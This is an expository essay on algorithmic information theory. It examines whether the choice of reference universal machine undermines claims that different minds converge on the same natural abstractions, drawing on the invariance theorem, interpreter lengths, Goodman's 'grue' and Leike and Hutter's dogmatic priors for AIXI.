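# Does the choice of universal machine undermine claims of convergent natural abstractions?

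## Program length, reference machines and the claim that minds share abstractions

Algorithmic information theory measures the complexity of an object by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently developed the idea in the 1960s. Solomonoff wanted a theory of induction, which is how one should use past observations to decide what to expect next. Advocates of his approach treat program length as an exact form of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence.

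The natural abstraction hypothesis is much younger and comes from research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. It is the claim that many kinds of minds in the same environment converge on roughly the same high-level concepts, such as "tree" or "temperature". John Wentworth, an independent researcher, has developed it in essays and papers since about 2020.

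The length of a program depends on the machine or programming language it is written for. If minds settle on the simplest adequate model of what they observe, and which model is simplest depends on the machine, then two minds might form different concepts from the same data.

### Programs as descriptions

A Turing machine, the idealised computer that Alan Turing described in 1936, follows a finite list of rules for reading and writing symbols on a tape. Most Turing machines do one fixed job, but a universal machine can do the job of any of them. Given a coded description of a machine T and an input, it produces whatever T would produce from that input. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, lists Python, Lisp, C, the typesetting program TeX and the game Minecraft among the universal systems. There are infinitely many universal machines, and all of them can compute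 the same things. They differ in how they encode instructions and which operations they have built in, so the length of the program needed for a given task also differs.

A description of a string is a program that makes the machine print that string and then stop. A verbatim copy of one million zeros takes a million bits, but a program that prints them needs only a short loop and the number one million, which fits into 20 bits. For n zeros, the program needs a fixed-length loop plus at most about log₂ n bits for the number n. Strings this regular are rare. There are fewer than 2^(n−10) programs shorter than n−10 bits, and each prints at most one string, so fewer than one in a thousand n-bit strings have a description more than ten bits shorter than themselves.

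Kolmogorov complexity turns the idea into a number. Choose a universal machine U, the *reference machine*, and let K_U(x) be the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U output x:

K_U(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

Here |p| is the length of the program p. Textbooks usually soon drop the subscript U because of the invariance theorem below.

Solomonoff's step was to turn lengths into probabilities. Bédard pictures a monkey at a computer instead of a typewriter. Feed U random bits, one coin toss per bit, and ask how likely it is to output x. A particular program p comes up with probability 2^(−|p|), so the total is

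P_U(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), over all programs p with U(p) = x.

This is the *universal prior*, or Solomonoff prior. (The standard definition keeps the sum finite by requiring that no valid program be the beginning of a longer valid one.) Short programs dominate the sum. The coding theorem, as stated in *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025), puts P_U(x) within a constant factor of 2^(−K_U(x)), so one more bit of complexity roughly halves the probability.

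Prediction uses a close relative of this sum, which includes every program whose output begins with the data so far. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) compares Python programs for two continuations of ten zeros. A program that prints zeros forever takes two lines, while one that prints ten zeros and then ones takes six, because it has to keep count. With Python as the reference machine, one would therefore expect the prior to favour another zero. No general procedure can tell which programs will halt, so neither K_U nor the universal prior is computable, and a real mind could at best approximate them.

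### The invariance theorem

For any two universal machines U and V there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c.

This is the invariance theorem, and its proof relies on an interpreter. U can simulate V, so there is a U-program that reads any V-program and does what V would do with it. Putting this interpreter in front of the shortest V-program for x gives a U-program for x whose length is K_V(x) plus the length of the interpreter. The shortest U-program for x may be shorter than this but cannot be longer. The same interpreter works for every x, whether x is a million zeros or the text of an encyclopedia, so its length, c, is a constant.

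An interpreter in the other direction gives the same bound with U and V exchanged, so the two measures differ by at most the length of the longer interpreter. The length of such an interpreter is the *interpreter cost*, and the sum for both directions is the *two-way cost*. Bédard gives the example of Lisp and Python. For every string, the lengths of the shortest Lisp program and the shortest Python program differ by at most a fixed number that does not depend on the string. Program lengths appear as exponents in the universal prior, so an additive constant c becomes a factor of at most 2^c.

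The theorem requires U to accept the V-program at roughly its original length, as Bédard spells out. A machine can be universal in Turing's sense but require program number q to be written as a row of q ones. This lengthens every program it runs, so the theorem fails for such machines and the theory excludes them. The theorem sets no upper limit on c, although Kolmogorov thought a few hundred bits would be enough between natural choices of machine, according to a remark in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (2025).

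### The natural abstraction hypothesis

*Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) states the hypothesis in two parts. The first is that, for most physical systems, the information relevant far away from the system has many fewer dimensions than the system itself. The second is that a wide variety of cognitive architectures learn to use approximately the same low-dimensional summaries. The hypothesis also holds that human concepts are typically such summaries.

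A full description of a sealed container of gas, for example, lists the position and velocity of every molecule, some 10²³ of them in a few litres. The molecules collide chaotically, so even a tiny uncertainty about their current positions grows until nobody can predict their individual paths. The total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the container remain predictable because the motion conserves them. For a simple gas, those three quantities fix the temperature and pressure, and practically nothing else about the gas affects a thermometer on the wall. A mind that wants to predict events outside the container therefore has a reason to track temperature but not individual molecules.

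Wentworth divides the hypothesis into three claims: such compact summaries exist for most physical systems (abstractability), they are the ones people use in everyday thought (human-compatibility), and many kinds of mind find the same ones (convergence). He treats the first two as empirical and hopes for theorems about the third. Of the three, the choice of reference machine puts convergence in doubt. Physics determines how fast collisions scramble a gas, but which summary a mind finds may also depend on the mind.

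Minds can converge without every mind using every natural abstraction. People on an equatorial island may never form the concept of snow, as Wentworth grants in the comments on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. He claims there that natural abstractions are roughly discrete, so that if two people both have an intuitive notion of snow, their notions will not differ by an arbitrarily small amount. In *Natural Abstractions*, a critical review of Wentworth's programme, Erik, Leon and Lawrence (2023) use a gear to explain what this excludes. One mind might track the gear's rotation speed and temperature, while another might track only a mixture, a times the speed plus b times the temperature. Varying a and b gives a continuous range of mixtures, each keeping slightly different information, and the hypothesis requires that most minds do not use them.

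Erik and colleagues add that it is not yet clear which minds the claim covers. Wentworth's working answer at the time was distributed systems produced by local selection pressures. That would presumably include brains and trained neural networks but exclude many programs that someone could deliberately write.

### Where simplicity enters

Program length becomes relevant when we ask how a mind finds its concepts, although Wentworth's statement of the hypothesis doesn't mention it. Any finite set of observations fits countless models, so a mind needs some ranking of models before it sees the data. Children's learning shows how strong that ranking must be. In a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth observes that a baby learns the word "apple" from one or two examples. Learning it by eliminating every other possible way to sort one-megabyte images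 into apples and non-apples would take something like 2 to the power of a million examples. A preference for short programs is an obvious candidate for the ranking, and it is very general because it applies to anything a computer can model.

That ranking depends on the choice of machine. Neth's comparison reverses on a machine that has "some zeros, then ones" as a basic operation and must build endless zeros from other operations. Neth calls such a machine "gruesome", after a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Goodman's invented predicate "grue" applies to things that are green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. Every emerald anyone has seen so far is both green and grue. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart for blue as basic words would need a complicated definition for "green", even though green looks like the simpler concept to us. Two minds that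 had seen the same emeralds but used these different languages would hold different concepts and disagree about the colour of the next one. Sterkenburg (2026) writes in *Solomonoff Induction* that researchers widely see this dependence on the machine as a main challenge to Solomonoff's theory.

The difficulty also arises when two minds have to communicate. In the essay *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar*, a customer in a foreign bar points at an unfamiliar drink and asks for one of those. The customer and bartender are idealised minds that look for the shortest description of their data. If the customer sorts drinks by colour but the bartender sorts them by alcohol content, the customer may want a blue drink and get a pink one. The essay proves that two such minds can reach matching categories without exchanging much information, provided the drinks have the right structure. The proof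 also assumes that both minds use the same Turing machine, which is the assumption in dispute.

### Agreement in predictions and agreement in concepts

Two minds can agree in two ways. In *predictive convergence*, they come to assign the same probabilities to future observations. In *conceptual convergence*, they come to use latent variables that can be translated into each other. A latent variable, or latent, is an unobserved quantity that a mind's model uses to explain what the mind does observe, as a physicist might use temperature to explain the motion of molecules.

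Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when agents who agree in their predictions must also agree in their concepts. A version of the gas example shows that they do not always have to. Suppose Alice and Bob both study the left and right halves of a container of gas at equilibrium. Alice's latent is the temperature. Once she knows it, further detail about the left half does not improve her predictions about the right. Bob's latent is the complete state of every molecule in the left half. This also accounts for everything the two halves have in common, and Bob can assign exactly the same probabilities as Alice to every possible observation. Yet their latents are not equivalent, because the temperature can be calculated from Bob's latent but does not determine it.

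Wentworth and Lorell need to allow for Bob's choice, even though it may look perverse, because their main theorem concerns what Alice can guarantee no matter which latent Bob adopts. Its proof relies on the case where Bob takes one part of the data as his latent. They trace the general problem to the philosopher W. V. Quine, who popularised the point that models with identical predictions can have radically different internal structures.

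No observation favours Alice's model over Bob's, so more observations will not help us choose between them. Even if evidence eventually brings two minds' predictions together, their concepts may therefore still differ. Conversely, two weather forecasters may share the concept of temperature and disagree about tomorrow's temperature. Rejecting Bob's latent as needlessly complicated also requires a reference machine if "complicated" means "long to program".

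Suppose two minds observe the same environment and each prefers models with short programs, but one measures length by K_U and the other by K_V. Does the freedom to choose U and V remove the reason to expect predictive convergence between them, and does it also remove the reason to expect conceptual convergence?

Sceptics argue that no machine is neutral and that any concepts minds share reflect how similar the minds are. Defenders of Solomonoff's approach reply that the invariance theorem limits the difference between machines to a fixed constant, and they expect enough data to remove its effect. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem suggests defining shared abstractions by conditions on probabilities alone, which requires no measure of simplicity and therefore no choice of machine. One can also concede that contrived machines would prevent convergence, but hold that the minds evolution or training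 actually produces rank models similarly enough to converge.

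## How far a change of machine can reorder the simplest models

The invariance theorem limits how much the length of a model's shortest program can change when we switch reference machines. But a mind looking for the simplest adequate model compares the lengths for different models, and switching machines can change both lengths in a comparison. Suppose models a and b fit the same data and a is simpler on machine U. How different from U must a second machine, V, be for b to be simpler on V?

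### The reversal bound

Let α be the length of a U-interpreter on V, which lets V run U's programs, and β that of a V-interpreter on U. The invariance theorem gives one inequality for each, true of every x:

K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + α

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + β

Now let a be simpler than b by d bits on U, so that K_U(b) = K_U(a) + d. By the first inequality, moving to V can add at most α bits to the length of a. By the second, moving to V can take at most β bits off the length of b. Putting the two together,

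K_V(a) − K_V(b) ≤ α + β − d.

The left-hand side is b's lead over a on V. V reverses the order of the two models only if this lead is positive, which requires d, the gap between them on U, to be less than α + β.

Suppose that a takes 300 bits on U, b takes 350, and each interpreter takes 200. On V, a takes at most 500 bits and b at least 150, so b can be up to 350 bits shorter than a. Under the universal prior, a starts out about 2^50 (roughly a million billion) times as probable as b on U, but b could start out 2^350 times as probable as a on V. If b had taken 700 bits or more on U, no machine with interpreters of this length could have made b shorter than a.

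By the same reasoning, whichever adequate model is simplest on V takes at most 700 bits to describe on U: the 300 bits for a plus 400 bits for translating between the machines in both directions. This rules out the infinitely many models that need more than 700 bits on U, but still leaves an enormous number of candidates.

The bound describes the worst case. It is reached only if V has no shorter program for a than U's shortest program run through the interpreter, and U has no shorter program for b than V's shortest program run the same way. Many differences between machines do not affect the ranking. If V works exactly like U except that every program must begin with 30 zeros, then every model's shortest program is 30 bits longer and the order stays the same.

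### A machine on which any model costs one bit

A machine V that comes close to the worst case is easy to build for any model b, however long b's shortest program on U. V first reads one bit of its input. If the bit is 0, V outputs b and stops. If the bit is 1, V runs the rest of the input as a program for U. V is universal because it can run everything U can.

On V, the shortest program for model b is one bit long. The shortest V-program for any other model is a 1 followed by that model's shortest U-program, so it is exactly one bit longer than on U. In the example above, a goes from 300 bits to 301 and b drops from 350 to 1. The models other than b are in the same order on both machines.

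The two interpreters have very different lengths. Running U's programs on V takes one extra bit, so α is 1. In the other direction, appending a 0 to any V-interpreter on U gives a U-program that outputs b. That program must be at least 350 bits long, so β is at least 349. The interpreter is this long because it must contain the information needed to specify b, which is built into V rather than supplied by V's program for b.

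With α = 1 and β = 349, the reversal bound allows b a lead of at most 300 bits, and b leads by exactly 300. A real interpreter would be slightly longer than 349 bits because it also needs an instruction to check the first bit. Therefore, no general argument based only on interpreter lengths could give a much tighter bound.

Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, defend Solomonoff's theory and call machines like V a "philosophical nuisance". They compare V to a computer with a long, arbitrary number wired into its hardware, which nobody could build without already knowing the number. They also consider a programming language in which the letter j stands for a long string. "Print j" is a short program in that language, but its translation into the processor's own instructions includes the whole string.

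Their remedy is to assume that a short interpreter exists between any two natural systems. If "short" means at most c bits in each direction, the reversal bound implies that only models within 2c bits of each other can change places. But this is an assumption about which machines to allow, and it doesn't determine how large c is. Rathmanner and Hutter suggest calling a machine natural if it has a short interpreter on some agreed reference machine, but concede that choosing the most natural machine as the reference would be circular.

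### How many models a machine can favour

A machine can make any particular model cheap, but it can't make many models cheap at once. The limit comes from Kraft's inequality, which applies to machines on which no valid program is the beginning of another:

Σ 2^(−K_V(x)) ≤ 1, summed over all objects x.

Bédard proves it by assigning each program the interval of numbers between 0 and 1 whose binary expansion begins with that program. The program 0 gets the lower half, 10 gets the third quarter, and in general an n-bit program gets an interval of length 2^(−n). No program is the beginning of another, so the intervals do not overlap, and their total length cannot exceed 1. The sum above counts only the shortest program for each object, so it cannot exceed 1 either.

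If N objects can each be described in k bits or fewer, each adds at least 2^(−k) to the sum. The sum is at most 1, so N × 2^(−k) is also at most 1, and N is at most 2^k. On any machine, at most 1,024 objects can be described in ten bits or fewer.

Programs therefore share a fixed amount of room, and shorter programs take up more of it. In one of Bédard's examples, eight horses run many races and the winners must be transmitted in as few bits as possible. The best code gives the favourite a one-bit codeword, the next three horses two, three and four bits, and the four outsiders six bits each, which uses all the room. A one-bit codeword for one of the outsiders would take half the room, and the other seven horses could fit into the remaining half if each of their codewords grew by one bit. In the same way, the one-bit machine gives one model a one-bit program and makes the programs for all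 the others one bit longer.

The inequality also limits how much of U's ranking V can overturn. If a model x is at least s bits shorter on V than on U, then 2^(−K_U(x)) is at most 2^(−s) times 2^(−K_V(x)). By Kraft's inequality, the weights 2^(−K_V(x)) sum to at most 1, so the weights of all such models on U sum to at most 2^(−s). The models that are ten or more bits shorter on V therefore have a combined weight on U of less than a thousandth, out of a maximum of 1 for all models.

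This is limited comfort to anyone who hopes for convergence, because promoting a single rival is enough to change which model is simplest. A machine can also promote many models at once. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2004), in *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?*, prove the invariance theorem with a universal machine that uses a numbered list of all programming languages. Its input consists of e zeros, then a 1, then a program in language number e. Language number 1,000 therefore needs a prefix of 1,001 bits, and moving it to position zero would shorten the prefix to one bit. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff also describe a more compact way to encode the number, which would shorten the prefix to 21 bits without moving the language.

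Renumbering the list leaves the language itself unchanged, but it makes everything short in that language short on the universal machine too. If the language has "grue" as a basic word, a whole family of models that use it rises in the ranking together. Kraft's inequality still limits how many models can have short descriptions, but not which ones.

### How long real interpreters are

The theorem allows α and β to be any size, so finding their actual size requires looking at particular machines. In *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information*, first published in Russian in 1965, Kolmogorov (1968) doubted that anyone could single out one universal machine without being arbitrary. But in the passage that Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff quote, he expected reasonable choices to agree to within "hundreds of bits instead of tens of thousands", which would be close enough to speak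 of *the* complexity of the text of *War and Peace*.

A few hundred bits hardly matter for a novel of that length, which takes millions of bits even after good compression, but they matter a great deal for a model that takes only 300. Zenil, Hernández-Orozco and colleagues (2016), in *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy...*, stress that the constant has its greatest effect on short strings. They add that the theorem doesn't determine how the difference between two machines changes as strings get longer. The difference might settle early, or it might first grow for a long time within the limit. The simplest models by definition have short programs, so the choice of machine affects them most.

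In *Binary Lambda Calculus and Combinatory Logic*, Tromp (2006) replaced the unknown constants with measured ones. Lambda calculus is a minimal programming language in which everything, including data, is a function. Tromp's version writes it in bits: 00 starts the definition of a function, 01 applies one function to another, and a row of ones ending in a zero refers to a variable. An interpreter for this language, written in the language itself, takes 210 bits. The universal Turing machine that the physicist Roger Penrose constructed in *The Emperor's New Mind* takes 5,495 bits, and a self-interpreter for Brainfuck, a deliberately minimal language with eight instructions, takes 1,269.

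Self-interpreters like these show how compactly a language can describe its own rules, but they do not measure the two-way cost. A language could have a very short self-interpreter simply because it has a built-in command for running its own programs. The reversal bound requires interpreters that run one language on a different one, and programmers have written several:

| Interpreter for | Written in | Length in bits |
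|---|---|---|
| Combinatory logic | Binary lambda calculus | 130 |
| Binary lambda calculus | Combinatory logic | 617 |
| Brainfuck | Binary lambda calculus (byte version) | 829 |
| Binary lambda calculus | Machine code for PC processors | 4,168 |
| A full-featured Lisp | Binary lambda calculus | about 164,000 |

The first two rows come from Tromp, who states the 617 without proof. Combinatory logic builds every program from two basic functions, S and K. Together, the two rows imply that translating a program into the other language and back adds at most 747 bits. If two models differ by 747 bits or more in one language, the simpler one cannot become the more complex one in the other.

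Tromp's later web page, *Binary Lambda Calculus*, supplies the Brainfuck interpreter and leaves the one in the opposite direction as an exercise for "die-hard Brainfuck programmers". The 521-byte machine-code interpreter comes from a programmer who publishes as justine (2022), who also mentions a 383-byte version. An interpreter in the opposite direction would be much longer, since a lambda-calculus program that imitated a PC processor would have to specify what each of the processor's hundreds of instructions does. *LambdaLisp* documents the last interpreter in the table, which is so long because it supports many features that a minimal Lisp would leave out.

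On these figures, Kolmogorov's expectation seems about right for small languages designed to be concise, but too optimistic for languages with many built-in features, because an interpreter has to implement each one.

These lengths are all upper limits, since someone may find a shorter interpreter. When Tromp first translated the 124-bit core of the combinatory-logic interpreter from lambda calculus into combinatory logic, the result took 536 bits. Better translation rules cut that to 275, and a more compact way of expressing recursion cut it to 263. Another of Tromp's constants, in a theorem about the complexity of pairs of objects, fell from 2,288 bits in the 2006 paper to 657 on the later page.

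Even the shortest possible interpreter would usually overstate how far two languages disagree about a particular pair of models. Most of a Lisp interpreter deals with matters such as reading brackets and managing lists, which give no special advantage to one model of the weather over another. Tromp's page has a telling example. A program that generates the prime numbers takes 167 bits in binary lambda calculus, and a compact one in Haskell, a full-scale programming language, takes 23 bytes, or 184 bits. The difference is 17 bits, although a complete Haskell interpreter would be vastly longer than that. (Both figures are for the best programs known, so the true minimum may be lower in either language.)

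The gap is larger in other comparisons. Tromp gives a 55-bit lambda-calculus program that outputs 65,536 ones. The file-compression programs gzip and bzip2 need 344 and 352 bits to describe the same output. Gzip and bzip2 are not universal machines, but the comparison shows that two sensible ways of describing data can differ by almost 300 bits even on a string this simple.

### Turning bits into observations

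A head start in the prior matters less as evidence accumulates. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between two models by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the observed data. If we express the odds in bits, by taking logarithms to base 2, the multiplication becomes addition, so a model that starts 350 bits behind catches up once the data have favoured it by 350 bits.

Suppose each observation favours a over b by 0.1 bits on average, so that a typically gives the actual outcome about 7 per cent more probability than b does. A coin that lands heads about 68 per cent of the time gives roughly this much evidence per toss that it is not fair. At that rate, the 350-bit lead that b can have on V takes 3,500 observations to cancel. After a further hundred observations, a is about a thousand times as probable as b. A mind that uses U favours a from the start, so it disagrees with a mind that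 uses V about which model is better for roughly the first 3,500 observations and then agrees with it.

By the same calculation, the measured two-way interpreter overhead of 747 bits between binary lambda calculus and combinatory logic corresponds to at most 7,470 observations. An overhead of 164,000 bits would correspond to at most 1.64 million. How long that takes depends on how often the source of evidence supplies an observation. For example, 3,500 observations take about an hour at one per second and nearly ten years at one per day.

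A single observation can also carry far more than 0.1 bits. Rathmanner and Hutter imagine an environment that repeatedly shows the same picture, which has a complexity of about a million bits. Before the first showing, the theory guarantees only that the predictor will make at most on the order of a million errors in total. After one showing, it guarantees that very few errors remain, because the predictor only has to copy what it has already seen. A single observation can even rule out a model entirely, whatever its lead, if the model gave that observation zero probability.

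The rate can also be zero for a long time. For example, one hypothesis might say that all emeralds are green, and another that all emeralds are grue, with the switch from green to blue set at the year 2100. Both predict green emeralds until 2100, so no number of emeralds observed before then reduces the lead of whichever hypothesis the machine favours. The first emerald observed after that date rules out one of them. How long a disagreement lasts therefore depends on when the rival models start to make different predictions, as well as on the length of the interpreter.

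It also matters whether we fix the machine before or after looking at the data. Rathmanner and Hutter acknowledge that for any short sequence and any finite continuation, one can choose a universal machine that predicts that continuation. The one-bit machine does this if b is a program that outputs the sequence and then the desired continuation. If we could choose a new machine after every observation, we could keep doing this however much data we had. But a fixed machine contains only a limited amount of information about b, and accumulating evidence against b eventually outweighs that information. The fixed machine is the relevant case for convergence because a mind can't redesign itself after every observation to protect a hypothesis. Theorems on merging predictions extend the result from two models to the whole universal prior.

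### Models that make the same predictions

All of this assumes that a and b eventually make different predictions. If they give the same probability to every possible sequence of observations, the ratio in Bayes' rule is always 1 and the odds never change. In the running example, a mind that uses U will always consider a about 2^50 times as probable as b, while a mind that uses V may always consider b up to 2^350 times as probable as a.

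To compare such models by length, we define a model's length as the length of the shortest program that specifies the joint probabilities of its latent variables and the observations. If we counted only predictions, a and b would have the same shortest program, because they make the same predictions and differ only in which latents they use and how those latents relate to the observations.

This case matters most for concepts because a mind's concepts correspond to the latents in its model. Evidence will eventually favour one of two models that make different predictions, and its latents with it, but it can't separate models that differ only in their latents. The mind's initial ranking decides between those, and if the mind ranks models by program length, the reference machine determines that ranking. More data doesn't change the result, so the choice of machine can't be dismissed here on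 the usual grounds that unlimited data will outweigh a fixed constant.

The gap between such models may also be small enough for V to reverse. Take again the two halves of a container of gas, where Alice's latent is the temperature and Bob's is the exact state of every molecule in the left half. Both models can start from the same program for the probabilities of everything observable. Alice's then needs a formula that calculates the temperature from the motion of the molecules, and Bob's needs an instruction to copy the state of the left half. Both additions are short, so the lengths of the complete models cannot differ by much more than the length of the longer addition. That difference could easily be less than the 747 bits that separate two of the most concise languages anyone has designed. It might not even favour Alice, since copying can take a shorter instruction than calculating.

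## The view that no machine is neutral and agreement reflects similar minds

Sceptics about convergence argue that whatever is simple on one machine is complicated on some other, and that a person used to either machine will find the other contrived. If nothing outside the two machines settles which is right, two minds that agree about what is simple must already have had similar machines, senses or aims. On this view, we can learn very little about the world from their agreement, because it reflects the similarity of the minds.

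### Gruesome machines

Goodman's predicate "grue" shows the symmetry in ordinary language. Whether a word's definition mentions observation depends on which words the speaker starts with. English speakers define "grue" as "green if already observed, otherwise blue", but a speaker who starts with "grue" and its counterpart for blue, which Goodman called "bleen", has to define "green" as "grue if already observed, otherwise bleen". People often object that "grue" is a trick because its definition mentions observation, but that speaker could make the same objection to "green".

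The same swap works on machines. A universal machine U becomes a different machine, V, if a device attached to its output leaves the first ten digits alone and swaps 0 and 1 in every later digit. A program that makes U print zeros forever makes V print ten zeros and then ones, and a program that makes U print ten zeros and then ones makes V print zeros forever. With this device attached to Python, Neth's line counts are reversed, so endless zeros take six lines and the changing sequence takes two.

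Unlike the one-bit machine, V contains no long arbitrary string. Flipping twice restores the original, so U and V can each simulate the other with the same short instruction to flip everything after the tenth digit. Rathmanner and Hutter's remedy was to admit only machines with short interpreters in both directions, which doesn't exclude V unless "short" means shorter than this instruction. But on U, a similar instruction makes the program for the changing sequence longer than the program for endless zeros, so a limit strict enough to exclude V would be about as small as the difference in simplicity it was meant to protect.

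Goodman himself explained our preference for "green" over "grue" by saying that "green" is *entrenched*, meaning that speakers have used it in many past predictions and have never used "grue". His explanation appeals to the speakers' history, as a sceptic about convergence would.

### Weighting machines by how easily they simulate one another

A defender of Solomonoff's approach might hope to separate natural machines from contrived ones without relying on taste. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller tried to do this by comparing how easily machines simulate each other. The idea came from a version of the one-bit machine, which needs far fewer bits to simulate an ordinary machine than an ordinary machine needs to simulate it. If contrived machines are generally hard to simulate, we could weight each machine by how easily the others simulate it, then average the machines' universal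 priors using those weights.

Müller turned this into a random walk that can start at any universal machine. Each step feeds the current machine a random bit. From then on, that machine behaves exactly like some machine, usually a different one, and the walk moves to that machine. The walk skips any bit that would lead to a non-universal machine. A walk that starts at a one-bit machine with a long built-in string leaves it at once and is very unlikely to return soon. If the walk eventually spent a fixed share of its time at each universal machine, those shares, called a stationary distribution, would be the natural weights.

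No stationary distribution exists. Müller proves this with an endless chain of universal machines, M₁, M₂, M₃, and so on. Machine Mᵢ reads i bits. If they are all zeros, it turns into an ordinary universal machine, and otherwise it turns into the next machine in the chain. The chance of moving along the chain is 1/2 from M₁, 3/4 from M₂ and 7/8 from M₃. The product of all these chances is about 0.289, so a walk that reaches M₁ has at least a 28 per cent chance of following the chain forever. Since every universal machine can lead to M₁, the walk eventually leaves each machine for good, and the long-run share of time it spends at each one is zero. Müller compares the chain to a computer virus because each machine mostly produces slightly modified copies of itself.

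Another of Müller's proofs explains the failure better. Attaching the same computable, reversible renaming of strings, such as flipping every digit after the tenth, to every machine's output doesn't change which machines simulate which. If machine A turns into machine B after reading a 1, then A with the renaming turns into B with the renaming after reading a 1. Weights based on this pattern of simulation must therefore make a string and its renamed version equally probable. But renamings can turn any string into infinitely many others, and infinitely many equal probabilities cannot add up to 1 or less unless they are all zero. The gruesome machine V is U with such a renaming attached, so Müller's test cannot distinguish them.

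The walk can have long-run weights if we restrict it to a smaller set of machines. In Müller's example, we choose a code word and an ordinary machine U, then alter every other machine so that the code word resets it to U. U then has a substantial long-run weight because we chose to send every machine back to it. Renaming the outputs of every machine in the set gives another set that works equally well, so no such set is uniquely natural.

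Müller interprets renaming physically. Before we can ask how complex the state of a box of gas is, we have to write the state down as a string. We could list the molecules' positions before or after their velocities, and in various number formats. Any two such encodings differ by a renaming. Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the machine-dependent constants will fail because of this ambiguity.

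That conclusion goes further than the theorems, which cover weightings that treat all renamings alike. Some renamings are far more complicated than others and arguably deserve less weight, but measuring how complicated they are requires choosing a machine. Using the smallest universal machine has the same problem. We can count the states and symbols of a Turing machine, but a program in lambda calculus has neither, so we would first have to decide which kind of machine to use.

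### Averaging over every machine

A mind that averages over all the universal machines still has to choose how to weight them. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) gives every universal machine some positive weight and averages their priors. It proves that the priors obtainable this way are exactly the universal priors of single machines, so choosing the weights leaves open the same set of priors as choosing a machine.

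To see why it removes none, let P be the universal prior of any machine, however gruesome, and let A be some average over all machines. P is a mixture of every hypothesis the theory allows, including A, so it contains A with some small weight. Removing part of that weight, a share δ of the total, and rescaling the rest gives P′, the prior of another universal machine. Mixing P′ with weight 1 − δ and A with weight δ gives P again, and this mixture is an average over all machines because A includes every one of them.

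A gruesome prior is therefore one of the possible averages. We have replaced the choice of a machine with a choice of weights, and the weights can favour anything a machine could. Young infers that if some class of machines is especially suitable for induction, it cannot allow arbitrary weights.

Young also shows that updating such an average on a set of data gives the prior of another universal machine. We can therefore redescribe a mind's past experience as its choice of machine. This is useful to a sceptic, because two minds might have similar machines only because they have had similar experiences.

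The preference for short programs does not provide a neutral core either. It comes from the fair coin tosses in the definition of the universal prior. Sterkenburg (2017) proved in *A Generalized Characterization of Algorithmic Probability* that other sources of random bits lead to the same class of priors, as long as the source is computable and gives no single infinite sequence a positive probability, and the universal machines are compatible with it. One such source is a coin that lands heads nine times in ten. With that coin, a program of a hundred heads is far more probable than a program of ten tails, although it is ten times as long. The class of universal priors therefore does not depend on equating "probable" with "short".

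### When a mind chooses what it observes

A mind that only observes receives the same data whatever it believes, so a bad universal machine causes it to make only a limited number of errors on a given sequence. Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that this limit can disappear when the mind also acts. They study AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter defined in 2000. At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It has a universal prior over computable environments and chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward, giving less weight to later rewards.

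Leike and Hutter's main example is the *dogmatic prior*, which can be built for any computable policy, such as "stay in this room". A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation. The construction combines an ordinary universal prior, ξ, with one special environment. In this environment, an agent that stays in the room observes exactly what ξ predicts, while an agent that leaves goes to "hell" and gets a reward of 0 forever. The dogmatic prior gives weight 1/2 to the special environment and weight ε/2 to ξ, where ε is a small number such as 0.01. It is still a universal prior because it gives every environment in ξ a positive probability.

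While the agent stays in the room, the special environment and ξ give the same probability to everything it observes. Bayes' rule therefore leaves the odds between them at 100 to 1. At those odds, the expected value of leaving is at most 0.01/1.01, or just under 0.01, even if every other environment offers the maximum reward outside. If the value of staying under ξ is 0.3, the agent stays. It keeps staying as long as that value is more than 0.01, so it never makes the observation that would rule out the special environment.

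The policy was arbitrary, so for any computable policy there is a universal machine that makes AIXI follow it almost perfectly. In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted digit and 0 for each mistake, an agent that is dogmatic about a policy that gets only every third digit right averages 1/3, less than it would get by guessing at random. Leike and Hutter conclude that there can be no invariance theorem for AIXI. They draw a similar conclusion about a measure of intelligence proposed by Shane Legg and Hutter, which averages an agent's reward over all computable environments using a universal prior. On a suitable machine, doing nothing gets almost the highest possible score.

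A limit on interpreter length may exclude dogmatic machines with complicated policies, but a policy like "do nothing" adds very little length. Leike and Hutter worked out upper limits for these lengths. Running an ordinary machine's programs on the dogmatic machine takes at most log₂(1/ε) extra bits, rounded up, which is 7 bits when ε is 0.01. Running the dogmatic machine's programs on the ordinary machine takes at most the combined length of a self-interpreter, a description of the policy and a description of ε, plus a fixed number of bits.

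The reply works better against their other example, the *indifference prior*, which makes all actions look equally good to an agent that lives for m steps. This prior comes from a machine on which each program begins with m arbitrary bits. These bits scramble the agent's actions, so averaged over all programs, its choices make no difference to what it expects. Running ordinary programs on this machine takes m extra bits, so the machine clearly fails the test for a long-lived agent.

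Even where the test works, someone has to choose the universal Turing machine (UTM) on which to measure the interpreters and the policy. A policy that has a long program on U may have a short one on another machine. As Leike and Hutter put it, the requirement "just pushes the choice of the UTM to the reference machine."

Their result has limits. An agent that cares only about its next reward predicts well with any universal machine, because no threat of later punishment can deter it. AIXI always learns to predict the rewards of the actions it takes. The problem also lies partly in how AIXI chooses its actions. Leike (2016) proved in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that a different method, Thompson sampling, eventually does as well as the best policy. The agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if that environment were real.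 With the dogmatic prior above, about one pick in a hundred would come from ξ, so the agent would eventually leave the room.

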